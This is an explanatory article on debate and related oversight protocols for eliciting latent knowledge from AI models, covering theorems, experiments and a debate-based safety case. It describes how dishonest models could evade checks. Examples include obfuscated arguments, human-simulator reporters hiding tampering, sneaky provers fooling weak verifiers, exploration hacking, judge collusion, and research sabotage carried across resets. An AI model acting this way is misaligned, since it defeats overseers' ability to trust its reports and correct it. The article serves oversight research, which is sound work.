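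The error affected the main theorem of the 2025 preprint. Its definition limited changes in conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others). The July 2026 revision uses the probability of each subclaim by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who have since joined as co-authors, found and fixed the mistake.

The estimator also needs more computation than the paper's word "comparable" suggests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good enough estimator exists, with a size that grows in proportion to 2^(3*q*) when the prover makes *q* subclaims at a time. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and more than 10^54 for the 60 studies, so the prover would have to break that claim up in smaller stages. A smaller estimator may exist, but the theorem doesn't provide one. Nobody could run the procedure that the proof uses to build its estimator,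 because each step requires the true answers, so training would have to find a similar estimator some other way.

The guarantee assumes that the two models have similar abilities and knowledge. When a commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't, Irving replied that a much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator can't defend against. This matters for latent knowledge because a prover that can hide a relevant fact from the estimator has the kind of advantage the proof assumes it doesn't have. Irving also acknowledged that systematic errors in human judgment could undermine the result, since the last round treats the person's verdict as correct.

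### Random checks in place of estimates

In 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The claimant splits its claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. The critic calculates how many errors it would take to overturn the claim. If the argument is more sensitive to errors than an agreed limit *ρ* allows, the claimant loses at once. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, and the claimant has to defend it in the next round. A person judges the last subclaim.

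If the claimant says that 40 of the 60 studies support its conclusion, the critic picks one of the 40 at random. If the conclusion is false, at least 10 of them must be wrong, so the critic has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a wrong one. But if the claimant says that 50 out of 99 studies agree, a single error would reverse the majority, and the critic wins by pointing this out. The critic only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the studies, not which ones are wrong. It can then use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to calculate the probabilities for its choice.

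Over *d* rounds, the critic catches a false answer with probability at least 1 ÷ *ρ*^*d*. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 5, that is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,100 runs, each needing one human judgment, would catch it 95% of the time. But if every claim had 60 subclaims, the full argument would end in about 778 million subclaims. For the 1,000-step argument, split ten ways three times, *ρ* is 10 and the chance is 1 in 1,000, the same as when checking one random step.

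Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory, which they show is equivalent to the stability condition. Their protocol therefore accepts no arguments that prover-estimator debate excludes, but it offers stronger guarantees for those it accepts.

Prover-estimator debate limits a liar's reward only on average over many questions, so it could fail on particular ones. The new protocol's guarantee is worst-case, meaning that the guaranteed chance of catching a false answer applies to each question.

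The protocols also differ in why honesty is the best strategy. In prover-estimator debate, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses its best response. The right estimator can therefore depend on the prover in a complicated way, and training has to keep adjusting it as the prover changes. Li and colleagues make honest play a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is each side's best choice whatever the other does. They expect this to make training more stable, but they have not trained any models.

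They call the protocol instance-optimal. It is possible to be optimal only for the hardest problems in a class and wasteful on the rest. Here, the claim is that for each particular argument, no protocol can get by with substantially fewer human judgments. More exactly, if every split has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, and *ε* is the highest error rate allowed, the number of human judgments must be at least

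(1 − 2*ε*) × *ρ*^*d*.

With *ρ* = 4, *d* = 5 and an error rate of 5%, this is about 922. The protocol's 3,100 is within a small constant factor of it.

The lower bound assumes that the final claims are all different and that human judgment is a black box: a protocol can use a person's verdict but not information about how the person reaches it. Researchers in other areas of complexity theory have gained a lot by dropping the black-box assumption, but doing so here would require something like the program code for human judgment, which Li and colleagues consider implausible.

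They leave open whether a protocol could do better by using the critic's ability to solve the same problems as the claimant. Barnes hopes for something similar. In some long arguments, the debaters' concepts would let them quickly recognise which part was wrong, as a mathematician may see at once that a proposed lemma is false. If a debater could show the judge that it would recognise such an error, its failure to find one would be evidence for the argument.

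### Checking one model's claim

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* drops the second model and has a person question the one that made the claim. The person accepts the claim only after it passes enough checks, and rejects it as soon as it fails one or time runs out. The model can explain itself at length, but its explanations don't count as evidence, so a persuasive consultant loses much of its advantage.

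Every check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, no matter how the model answers. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement for this to be true, such as no speaker having two sessions at once, and checks randomly chosen requirements against the original records. If one of 20 requirements fails, each check has a 1-in-20 chance of finding it.

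The organiser keeps a running value that starts at 1. Let *q* be the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and *c* the lowest chance that the organiser performs it correctly. Each pass multiplies the value by

1 ÷ [1 − *c* × (1 − *q*)].

If the organiser wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim, they accept when the value reaches 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. With 20 requirements and perfect checking, this takes 59 passes.

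Each extra check is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. The organiser needs 60 passes, and if they perform each check correctly 99% of the time, the protocol guarantees only a 55% chance of accepting a correct schedule, even if the model always answers adequately. Going through all 20 requirements once would be easier. With 1,000 requirements, the organiser would need almost 3,000 random passes, so this method, like debate, has trouble with a single hidden error.

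It works much better where one check can expose an error anywhere in the answer. To check a claimed product of two large tables of numbers, a person can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time. In the paper's example, five such checks keep the chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%, while a person who does the whole multiplication once accepts a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time. These figures depend on assumptions about how tiring each task is, and if the tasks are assumed to be less tiring, the single multiplication also meets the 5% target.

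The main drawback for eliciting latent knowledge is that the model gets no reward for volunteering information. The checks test only the claim the person asked about, so if the schedule has a problem that isn't on the organiser's list, the model can leave it out and still pass. In a debate, an opponent that knew about the problem could win by raising it.

### What researchers have tested

The protocol by Li and colleagues exists only as a proof. The one-model protocol was tested in simulations in which a second language model played the person, using difficult questions from two science and general-knowledge benchmarks. The answers that the second model accepted without revision were more accurate than the others for some pairs of models but not all. It also rejected most of the wrong answers that the first model was told to defend. No people took part, so the simulations don't show how reliably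 a person would carry out the checks.

A first trial of prover-estimator debate went badly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, as prover and estimator on questions from QuALITY. Stronger language models stood in for the human judge. The estimator learned from how close its probabilities came to these judges' verdicts, and the prover learned from its debate rewards.

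The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% over up to 100 rounds of training, with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward remained mostly negative, and its behaviour changed little. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did not improve steadily either. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator rated almost everything near 50%, even though it had access to the passage.

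Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn, but their experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the models being too weak. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward only if it can split a claim sensibly and answer the parts, and these provers could do neither reliably. The debates were also short, and none contained a deliberately hidden flaw, so the experiment didn't test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation. Guan and Hou say that the results don't refute the theory.

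Irving wrote in 2025 that most experiments on scalable oversight since the original debate paper had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. One proposal from the discussion with Barnes is to ask whether a textbook uses a certain theorem to prove another, and to show the textbook's proof only to the debaters. A dishonest debater could then present a different correct proof, and the honest debater would have to argue from a sense of which proof a textbook would use. Barnes would like future experiments to use well-trained judges who study each debate closely, and to test whether they reach the right answer very reliably rather than whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

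## Knowledge that may not be expressible as an argument

A better protocol can let a judge trust a longer argument, but a model may know something that nobody could put into an argument people can follow. In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues argued that even if researchers overcame every other problem with debate, it would still not solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Christiano, who had helped to invent debate, thought that its most severe difficulties were those that remain even if it works as intended. A commenter on *elk shaving*, a post that criticised ELK as too narrow, likewise described ELK as largely an attempt to overcome the limits of debate and similar methods.

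### How debate could work and still fail

The vault's owners can produce better labels if they learn more about the world. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean everything people normally do to improve their understanding, from reading a book to running an experiment. AI assistants could speed this up if people could trust them. Debate is one proposal for making them trustworthy. Others, such as iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, also rely on breaking a task into smaller parts until a person can judge the smallest ones directly. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods succeed, so the assistants do research as well as they can and describe the results honestly.

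A trusted operator who has learned from these assistants can attack the camera in new ways and then label the footage correctly. A reporter that simulates people as they were before this research will get those cases wrong. Debate therefore rules out some dishonest reporters that ordinary labels would miss.

The predictor learned about the world through gradient descent, which makes whatever small changes improve the forecasts, whether or not anyone could understand them. Science proceeds by changes that people do understand, so there is no particular reason to expect both to reach the same knowledge with the same effort.

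Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They compare a more powerful future version with a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second model could easily cost far more to train. They also imagine a future in which training large networks is the best way to understand biology, and people know nothing about these networks except that they predict well.

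Suppose that training the vault's predictor takes 100 units of computation, and that the owners can use 10 more to make it honest. Those 10 units are enough for assisted research that teaches people about 500 ways of tampering with the camera. The predictor has also learned to exploit an effect in the camera's transistors, and teaching people about that would take 1,000 units. The owners train their reporter on cases labelled by people who know about the 500 ways. A reporter that predicts what these people would conclude can match every label, and neither the people nor their assistants will see anything wrong with it. But it will still report that the diamond is safe when a plan exploits the transistor effect.

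This argument depends on the limit of 10 units. With 1,000, people could learn about the transistors and produce labels that expose the bad reporter. Christiano and colleagues impose the limit because they want a competitive method, meaning one that needs only slightly more computation than training the same system without trying to make it honest. Owners could avoid the problem by refusing to use an AI whose plans they don't understand. But if such plans prove very effective, someone will have a strong incentive to use them anyway, and a precaution that makes training 11 times as expensive is easy to skip.

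An operator might accept that burden for a few decisions with very high stakes. Accepting it once would not be enough, though, because a larger predictor trained the following year may have learned other things that people don't understand.

The argument also shows only a possibility. Christiano and colleagues call it plausible that the understandable version of the predictor's knowledge would take much more computation, but they don't estimate how often this would happen. They focus on the worst case because they fear that a method that relies on people keeping up with AI could fail with little warning soon after AI overtakes people in important fields.

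Debaters that share the predictor's computation also have an advantage over assistants that have to discover everything for themselves. They already have the knowledge and only need to explain it, which may take much less work. How much this helps depends on whether the knowledge can be explained in steps that people can follow.

### Knowing by steps and knowing by generalising

Barnes and Christiano hypothesised that there are broadly two ways to know something. One is to reason step by step, as in logic or arithmetic. The other is to learn from data and generalise, as when someone recognises a pattern. Debate checks claims in the first way, by going through steps.

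The steps in a debater's argument don't have to be the ones the model took to reach its answer. A model might add two large numbers by a shortcut that nobody understands, and a debater could still prove the answer with the column method taught in schools. Barnes and Christiano thought it plausible that a substantial proportion of what a model knows can be supported by an argument, perhaps an extremely long one, in which a person could understand each step.

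Experience with human experts made some researchers less hopeful about using arguments to convey expert knowledge to laypeople. Experts seem to be justifiably 90% confident in a claim much more often than they could write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that would make a layperson equally confident. They often trust their concepts because of experience, without an argument from simpler principles to support them.

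One commenter on their post gives an example from physics. Someone who has solved many problems may feel that one approach to a new problem will get messy and that another will be cleaner. That feeling may be reliable, but in a debate the physicist can offer little more than "I've done a lot of these". The commenter concludes that debate probably doesn't work very well for knowledge gained by finding patterns in data.

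Some of this knowledge can be turned into explicit steps afterwards. A strong Go player may recognise a winning position at a glance, but can still prove it by playing out the game. A radiologist who recognises a tumour from thousands of earlier scans has no similar way to prove it. She can point to a shadow, but her reason for reading it as a tumour is all the scans she has seen. A biopsy would settle a dispute about her reading, but it would do so by providing a new measurement, which neither side could have supplied by arguing.

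People trust radiologists largely because of their record on cases that somebody later checked. A judge could trust a model for the same reason, but a human simulator would have just as good a record.

Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments a debate can verify. They thought researchers could respond either by identifying a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find any flaws, or by finding grounds for trusting what a model has learned from data without checking each case by debate.

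### Two barristers in the vault

Alex Ray, who worked on aligning language models, wrote in notes on the Alignment Forum that he was puzzled by the claim that debate would not solve ELK. He imagined two barristers, one trying to persuade the vault's owner to approve its plan and the other to reject it. Both have straightforward incentives to share evidence. The main weakness of debate he knew of was obfuscated arguments, which have a flaw that neither side can find, but the vault did not seem to be such a case. Learning one plain fact would change the owner's mind. If the barrister for approval responded with a convoluted argument, the owner could disbelieve any argument they found obfuscated.

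Ray doubted that Christiano could have missed this. Someone who called the vault scenarios "our examples", and so was presumably one of the report's authors, replied that the predictor's network of variables in those examples works "just because". To convince the owner that the diamond is in the room, a barrister would have to argue both that the network is a good explanation of reality and that it implies the diamond is there. The respondent thought that debate could not really handle this kind of knowledge.

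Christiano and colleagues mention a translator that might check for a diamond in the room by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. Suppose another pair, the 52nd and 90th, are equal whenever the footage will show a diamond.

| Situation | 38th and 187th | 52nd and 90th | Diamond in the footage | Diamond in the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy case, no theft | equal | equal | yes | yes |
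| Easy case, obvious theft | different | different | no | no |
| Disputed plan | different | equal | yes | the owner can't tell |

The barrister for rejection claims that the 38th and 187th variables track the diamond, while the barrister for approval claims that the 52nd and 90th do. The owner can confirm every value in the table, and both claims fit every case with a known outcome. "The diamond is gone" is a short statement, but there is no equally short proof that the owner should look at the 38th and 187th variables.

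The author also put the point in terms of complexity theory. A person might need to see only a small fragment of an exponentially large computation to judge a situation. But there may be no short proof that the fragment is the correct one, and other fragments would lead the person to a different verdict.

Ray then asked whether any fragment would do, as long as it led to the right verdict. For example, if a thief put a screen in front of the camera and took the diamond, he wondered whether the model could reveal something else that made the owner reject the plan. The author said this would not be enough, because in ELK the owner chooses what to ask about, and the model has to report what happened there instead of inventing something. Ray replied that he had missed this because he had pictured the system choosing what to show.

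Ray's barristers would do well whenever the world contains evidence that the owner can check, such as a command that switches the camera to a recording. The author's objection applies when the only evidence is the state of the predictor. The exchange doesn't settle which situation is more common. The debaters can sometimes use the predictor to produce evidence that the owner can check. For example, the barrister for rejection could use it to forecast what a guard would see on entering the room after the theft, and the owner could understand that footage without interpreting any variables. But this fails against a thief who steals the diamond only when nobody will find out, because sending in the guard would prevent the theft and the forecast would show the diamond on its pedestal.

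At the end of the exchange, Ray suggested that his own research might count as an ELK proposal, because he wanted to build models whose knowledge is not obfuscated in the first place. Elsewhere in the same notes, he argues for systems that people can understand throughout their development. A commenter objected that useful AI systems will need concepts that are new to people, and that these may be hard to convey, as "superstring" would have been to someone in the nineteenth century. Ray accepted that limiting a system to understandable reasoning would make it much less capable, but he saw no proof that the approach was impossible.

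### Imitative generalisation

If gradient descent is good at finding knowledge, people might use a similar search to improve their own understanding. This is the idea behind imitative generalisation, which Barnes and Christiano called "learning the prior". As Christiano and colleagues describe it, the method considers many possible changes to how people think about the world. For each change, it trains a model to imitate the predictions that a person, helped by AI assistants, would make after adopting it. It then searches for the change that leads to the best predictions.

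Let *z* be a proposed change, and let *P*(*v* | *a*, *z*) be the probability that a person who had adopted *z* would give to footage *v* after the actions *a*. In a simple version, the search picks the *z* with the largest value of

Σ log *P*(*vᵢ* | *aᵢ*, *z*),

where the sum covers all the recorded cases. Suppose that people would normally give the correct footage a probability of 0.2 in each of ten cases. One proposed change is to believe that a certain sequence of commands corrupts the camera's memory. With this belief, they would give the correct footage a probability of 0.6 each time. The ten correct forecasts together become 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as probable, so the search strongly favours the new belief. Nobody needs to have discovered the effect by experiment or to have argued for it.

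A person could then use the improved understanding to operate the vault and label what happened. This answers the objection about the resources required, because the search is meant to find the best understanding possible with the available computation, including knowledge that would have taken ordinary research much longer. The method would also cover patterns that no debater could justify in steps, because people would adopt a belief based on how well it predicts. Christiano and colleagues consider the method even more speculative than debate.

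### When the best concepts are not human ones

The sum above measures only how well people predict the footage, so they score no better for keeping the concept of a diamond. Christiano and colleagues hope that the search would add, for instance, a better account of transistors and leave people's ideas about robbers and diamonds unchanged. In the worst case, the best account of the footage doesn't use those ideas, and people who adopted it could predict every pixel without knowing how to tell whether the diamond was in the room.

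In an ontology mismatch, a model represents the world using different concepts from the ones people use. Christiano and colleagues discuss several forms this could take. People may think in terms of solid objects while the model thinks in terms of atoms, though they use this example for convenience and don't think such a deep difference over physics is very likely. A model could also work at a higher level than people do, forecasting events from principles about the spread of ideas that never refer to what any individual believes or wants. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which the model's internal workings don't correspond to anything a person would recognise as a concept.

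In 2021, some researchers thought large language models might mostly use human concepts, or might do some of their thinking in ways that have no short explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have since produced readable descriptions from Claude's activations. These suggest that words can capture much of what such a model represents, but the part they miss could still matter.

Even with a severe mismatch, people might recover the meaning of the model's variables by studying them directly. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe from the aliens who run it. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules in that code. But people could watch the program run, see themselves walking and talking in the video it produces, and look for the parts of the code that correspond to familiar things. They might find the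 right correspondence within a few years, and it might be obvious once they found it.

Trainers could then use people's ability to recognise the right correspondence to train a reporter. But Christiano and colleagues wanted to describe how people would recognise it for any given model, and they could not yet do so. Searching for a correspondence in the obvious way might just produce a human simulator again. They were very unsure how the remaining work divided up, and estimated that this problem made up anywhere from 5% to 50% of the difficulty left in ELK.

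### Debates between several reporters

The debaters could also be reporters. In a counterfactual debate, several reporters compete to explain which of the predictor's internal features produced a forecast, and answer questions about what would have happened if something had been different. Each reporter starts from a diagram of causes and effects in the vault and learns how strongly each cause acts. The hope is that human simulators will struggle to give consistent answers, while direct translators can look up what the predictor has already worked out.

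Suppose that thieves who break into the vault fail to take the diamond 1% of the time. The camera's memory sometimes has a fault that makes it show the diamond half of the time, regardless of what is in the room. The fault has no effect on the thieves. In 1,000 break-ins with this fault, the footage will show a diamond in about 505. Someone watching might blame the fault in 305 of these cases and believe the diamond is safe in the other 200. A human simulator would therefore report that the diamond survives 20% of break-ins when the camera has the fault and 1% when it doesn't. An opponent can ask why a fault in the camera would protect the diamond, and the simulator has no good answer. A judge can see the problem without knowing what happened in any of the 1,000 cases.

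A bad reporter could learn to avoid such contradictions, as it could with the consistency checks that Christiano and colleagues considered. Competing reporters make that harder, since each one can choose questions that expose contradictions in the others' answers. But if translating initially takes a billion times as much computation as simulating a person, simulation would still take far less even if debate increased its computation 1,000-fold. Reporters trained on the same human judgments may also learn nearly identical models of a person. They would then give the same false answers, and the judge would learn no more than from one reporter.

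The diagram of causes and effects is the weakest part of the design. Whoever draws it has to know in advance which human concepts matter and how they relate to the predictor's variables. Much of that knowledge is in doubt when the predictor's ontology may not match the human one.

### Debaters that can read each other's activations

Letting debaters see each other's activations, as Irving and colleagues suggested, would make lies easier to find but not necessarily easier to prove. If one debater reports that the opponent's activations represent a theft, the opponent can claim that they represent something else, and the judge must again decide what two pairs of variables mean.

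Changing the activations may produce better evidence than reading them. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered Claude's activations to reverse the apparent reward for even numbers, anyone could see the effect in its answers. A debater in the vault example could similarly propose making the 38th and 187th variables equal and running the predictor again. If the predictor then forecasts that a guard will find the diamond, the judge has some reason to connect those variables with the diamond.

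The judge should require both sides to commit to the change and the expected result before anyone runs such tests, because a debater with enough variables to alter could probably find some combination that produces any forecast it wants. A single change could also affect several things, and the forecast would not show which of them mattered.

The value of a second debater also depends on how its knowledge differs from the first debater's. Two copies of a model know the same things, but if one can't express a fact in human terms, the other probably can't either. A different model might have concepts closer to the ones people use, and so be able to explain the fact. But it may not know when its opponent is lying, which is also a weakness of prover-estimator debate.

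### What a short argument can carry

Debate could still be useful for ELK despite these problems. Christiano and colleagues wrote that even some of the simplest approaches were largely unexplored and seemed likely to play a role in a practical attempt at alignment. Barnes and Christiano thought debate could verify some arguments that are too large for a person to understand without help. These arguments must be either small enough that the debaters can find any single flaw or robust enough that the conclusion holds unless there are many flaws. They may also have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

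The judge and both debaters also need to agree on what counts as a valid step. A reader of the 2020 post objected that most heated disputes come from conflicting worldviews, in which each mistaken belief protects the others. Two people with such worldviews can compare arguments at length without ever agreeing that a particular step has failed. A dispute over a recorded camera command avoids this problem because both people can look up the command, however different their views.

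The vault's owner can reject a plan on the basis of one checkable sign of tampering, without knowing how the tampering worked or what else the AI was thinking. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 plans, 100 of which involve hidden tampering, and 70 of those leave evidence that a debater could show in a short argument. If the owner rejects a plan only when a debater produces such evidence, debate can stop the 70, but the other 30 go ahead along with the safe plans.

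The owner could instead demand a short, sound argument that a plan is safe before approving it. The owner would then reject all 100 harmful plans. But if only 300 of the 900 safe plans have such an argument, the owner would also reject 600 plans that would have protected the diamond. This is another way of losing competitiveness, and an owner whose rivals approve every plan that looks good on camera will be under pressure to go back to the weaker rule.

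## Training models on the results of debates

Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way of training, which spares users from running a debate over every question.

During training, two copies of a model debate a question, a judge gives a verdict, and a program turns the verdict into a reward for each copy. Gradient descent then makes the model more likely to produce statements that earned more reward. This process repeats over many thousands of debates. The developers then remove the opponent and the judge, and the model answers alone. It no longer receives rewards, so it will be honest only if training has made it tend to answer honestly.

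As with any labels, judges' mistakes do the most harm when they follow a pattern. Suppose judges always side with a popular misconception on one recognisable kind of question, which makes up a fifth of the total, and are right on all the others. Their accuracy is 80%, but a model trained on their decisions learns to repeat the misconception whenever that kind of question comes up.

The effect of training also depends on whether the debaters choose their answers. If developers assign the sides, a model practises defending wrong answers as often as right ones, and the reward doesn't train it to prefer true answers. Developers could still use such debates to get better verdicts, then use those verdicts to reward another model's answers.

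### Training debaters by self-play

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first gain in judges' accuracy from training models to win debates. Ansh Radhakrishnan had tried such training the year before and found no significant gain.

The researchers used Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, and the QuALITY stories, which the judge could not see. Each debater argued for an assigned answer in an opening statement and one further speech. The model first learned to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters, and then debated copies of itself. For each of the trained debater's turns, the researchers sampled two speeches and continued the debate from both. The reward *r* for a speech was the judge's average final confidence in that debater's answer.

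Training then compared the two speeches. It adjusted the model so that its preference for the first speech over the second approached

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−7 × (*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

The target was 67% if the first speech led to an average confidence of 70% and the second to 60%, and 94% if the figures were 90% and 50%. Standard direct preference optimisation records only which speech was better.

The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies. Without this training, it agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although half the consultants were defending a wrong answer.

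The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the version that had only imitated transcripts. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters. The rewards had depended only on the judge's confidence, with no bonus for being right. Training consultants the same way made them more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

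Trained debaters also quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as they had before training. Trained consultants repeated themselves, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in the first. When GPT-4o, which had no special training, judged the same models, it ranked the debaters almost exactly as the original judge had but agreed much less about the consultants, so some of what the consultants had learned probably worked only on the original judge.

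Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three forms of consultancy. Averaged over all stages of training, judges were right 68% of the time with one consultant, 72% when the researchers averaged two separate sessions (one for each answer), 75% when judges read both consultants together, and 77% with debate. Debates without a second speech, in which the debaters could not reply to each other, worked just as well. Judges therefore benefited mostly from seeing the evidence for both answers, and there was little sign that refutation changed their minds.

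This supports one part of the case for debate training, since competition taught the model to reveal more of the text. It does not show that the model became more honest, because the debaters practised defending both right and wrong answers, and the researchers measured the judge's accuracy, not what the model would say when questioned alone.

### Verdicts as labels for a stronger model's answers

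*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, examines the use of a weaker judge's verdicts as labels for training a stronger model. One instance of the stronger model, the proposer, writes an answer to a problem and argues for it. Another instance, the critic, decides whether it agrees and argues for its own view, so neither has to defend a claim it rejects. The judge sees the problem, the answer and the arguments, and labels the answer right or wrong. The paper compares this with consultancy, in which only the proposer argues.

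The researchers used 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. A program can check both kinds of answer, so the researchers could tell when a label was wrong.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge who approves everything. For each of the two labels, "right" and "wrong",

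F1 = 2 × correct uses ÷ (2 × correct uses + missed uses + mistaken uses),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right and the judge approves all of them. Its accuracy is 75%, but its F1 is 0.86 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

Gains in the table are in hundredths of macro-F1, and asterisks mark statistically significant results. The last column shows how often the judge had checked the matter for itself, among reviewed transcripts in which its verdict was correct.

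| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0* | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0* | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7* | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
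| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

When the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3, which they treat as the more reliable figure.

They attribute the split between the first three rows and the last two to whether the critic had an advantage the judge could use. Where debate helped, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was on its own. In the last two rows, critic and judge were about equally good. Those judges also tended to stop checking once a critic had spoken and simply summarise its disagreement. Both problems appeared in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, and five pairs are too few to establish a rule. But developers could measure both before relying on a judge.

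Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. In the first three rows, they approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This helps training more than approving more right answers would, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model bad reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Speeches after the critic's opening rarely changed the verdict, which was the same in 94% to 99% of cases when the debate ended there. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant did not close the gap with debate, so the benefit did not come just from using more computation.

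The improved judges scored within 3 points of the critic, which suggests that they adopted the critic's opinion along with its mistakes. The critics mostly erred by approving wrong answers. A model trained on these labels might therefore learn the errors that critics approve, but the researchers did not train any model on them. Their critics also had no reason to keep quiet about a fault they had noticed.

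### Rewarding answers that a weak checker can follow

Before that study, OpenAI had tried training a model directly against a weak checker. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school maths problems. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

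To keep the solutions readable, the researchers alternated between training a small verifier and a larger prover:

1. The verifier learns to score solutions, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover learns two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong ones that do.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and the cycle repeats.

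In the main experiment, the verifier was trained with about a thousandth as much computation as the prover. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People also got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although they took no part in its training. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, and people seemed to miss more of them, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The helpful prover remained less accurate than the model trained only to give correct answers, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax.

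Here the sneaky prover partly acts as an opponent, because it gives the verifier practice in spotting lies. But it never responds to the helpful prover, and the verifier reads each solution alone. The rewards also depend on an answer key. When the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, it eventually learned to do so with wrong answers, and they stopped each round once accuracy had fallen below 20%. Retraining the verifier on these failures generally delayed the next collapse, but it also required an answer key, which nobody has for questions about hidden tampering.

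A more capable verifier is not necessarily better. When Kirchner and colleagues made the verifier as large as the prover, it did not become more robust from round to round. They suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, although poor training settings might also explain the result. The same could happen in debates where the judge is a model closely related to the debaters.

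A solution that people can check doesn't necessarily show how the model reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting one model reason freely and training another to rewrite the result for readers, partly because training pressure on the reasoning itself could teach a model to hide its intentions.

### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers would have to show before relying on a model trained this way. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The one in this paper concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed time, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The operators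 then reset the datacentre.

The argument depends on four claims:

1. Training has reached a point where neither debater could gain much by playing differently.
2. At that point, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. Its error rate stays below a set limit while it is in use.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues call the agent honest if its answers are correct, so the second claim concerns what others would call truthfulness.

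**Training has found the best play.** Developers can see when rewards have stopped rising, and the self-play experiments show that training can improve debaters. But rewards also stop rising if a model avoids certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never raise a strong objection, to keep people from learning about it, so the objection never earns a reward. Buhl and colleagues list several possible tests, such as training one debater further while holding the other fixed and checking whether the fixed one starts to lose. They do not yet know how to rule out exploration hacking, and they call this a major gap.

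**The best play gives correct answers.** Nobody can check the agent's hardest answers directly, so the developers compare debate with an ideal process that explores every argument and counterargument, with a judge ruling at the end of each branch. They must show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that the process itself is mostly right. A theorem about prover-estimator debate supports the first claim, provided the arguments are stable. The second claim has much less support. Some truths may have no step-by-step argument, and some falsehoods may have a convincing one, for example if a word changes its meaning between subclaims, which prover-estimator debate does not prevent.

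The judge in this design is a model that imitates people, so developers would have to limit both the errors people make and the errors the model makes in imitating them. The judge model might even collude with the debaters and deliberately misrepresent how people would judge.

To keep the agent accurate, Buhl and colleagues would continue training it during deployment on the results of debates that assess all its answers and actions. A finished paper would have to pass several debates in a row. If each of five debates missed a false claim 20% of the time and their failures were independent, all five would miss it in 0.03% of cases, but a shared blind spot might make all five miss it every time.

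**The remaining errors are tolerable.** Suppose a run involves 1,000 actions and effective sabotage takes 50 bad ones. An error rate of 1% allows about 10 bad actions, which is too few. If the agent could carry a plan from one run to the next, it could reach 50 in five runs, so the operators reset the datacentre to prevent this. The calculation is useless where a single wrong answer can do great harm, as it could in the vault.

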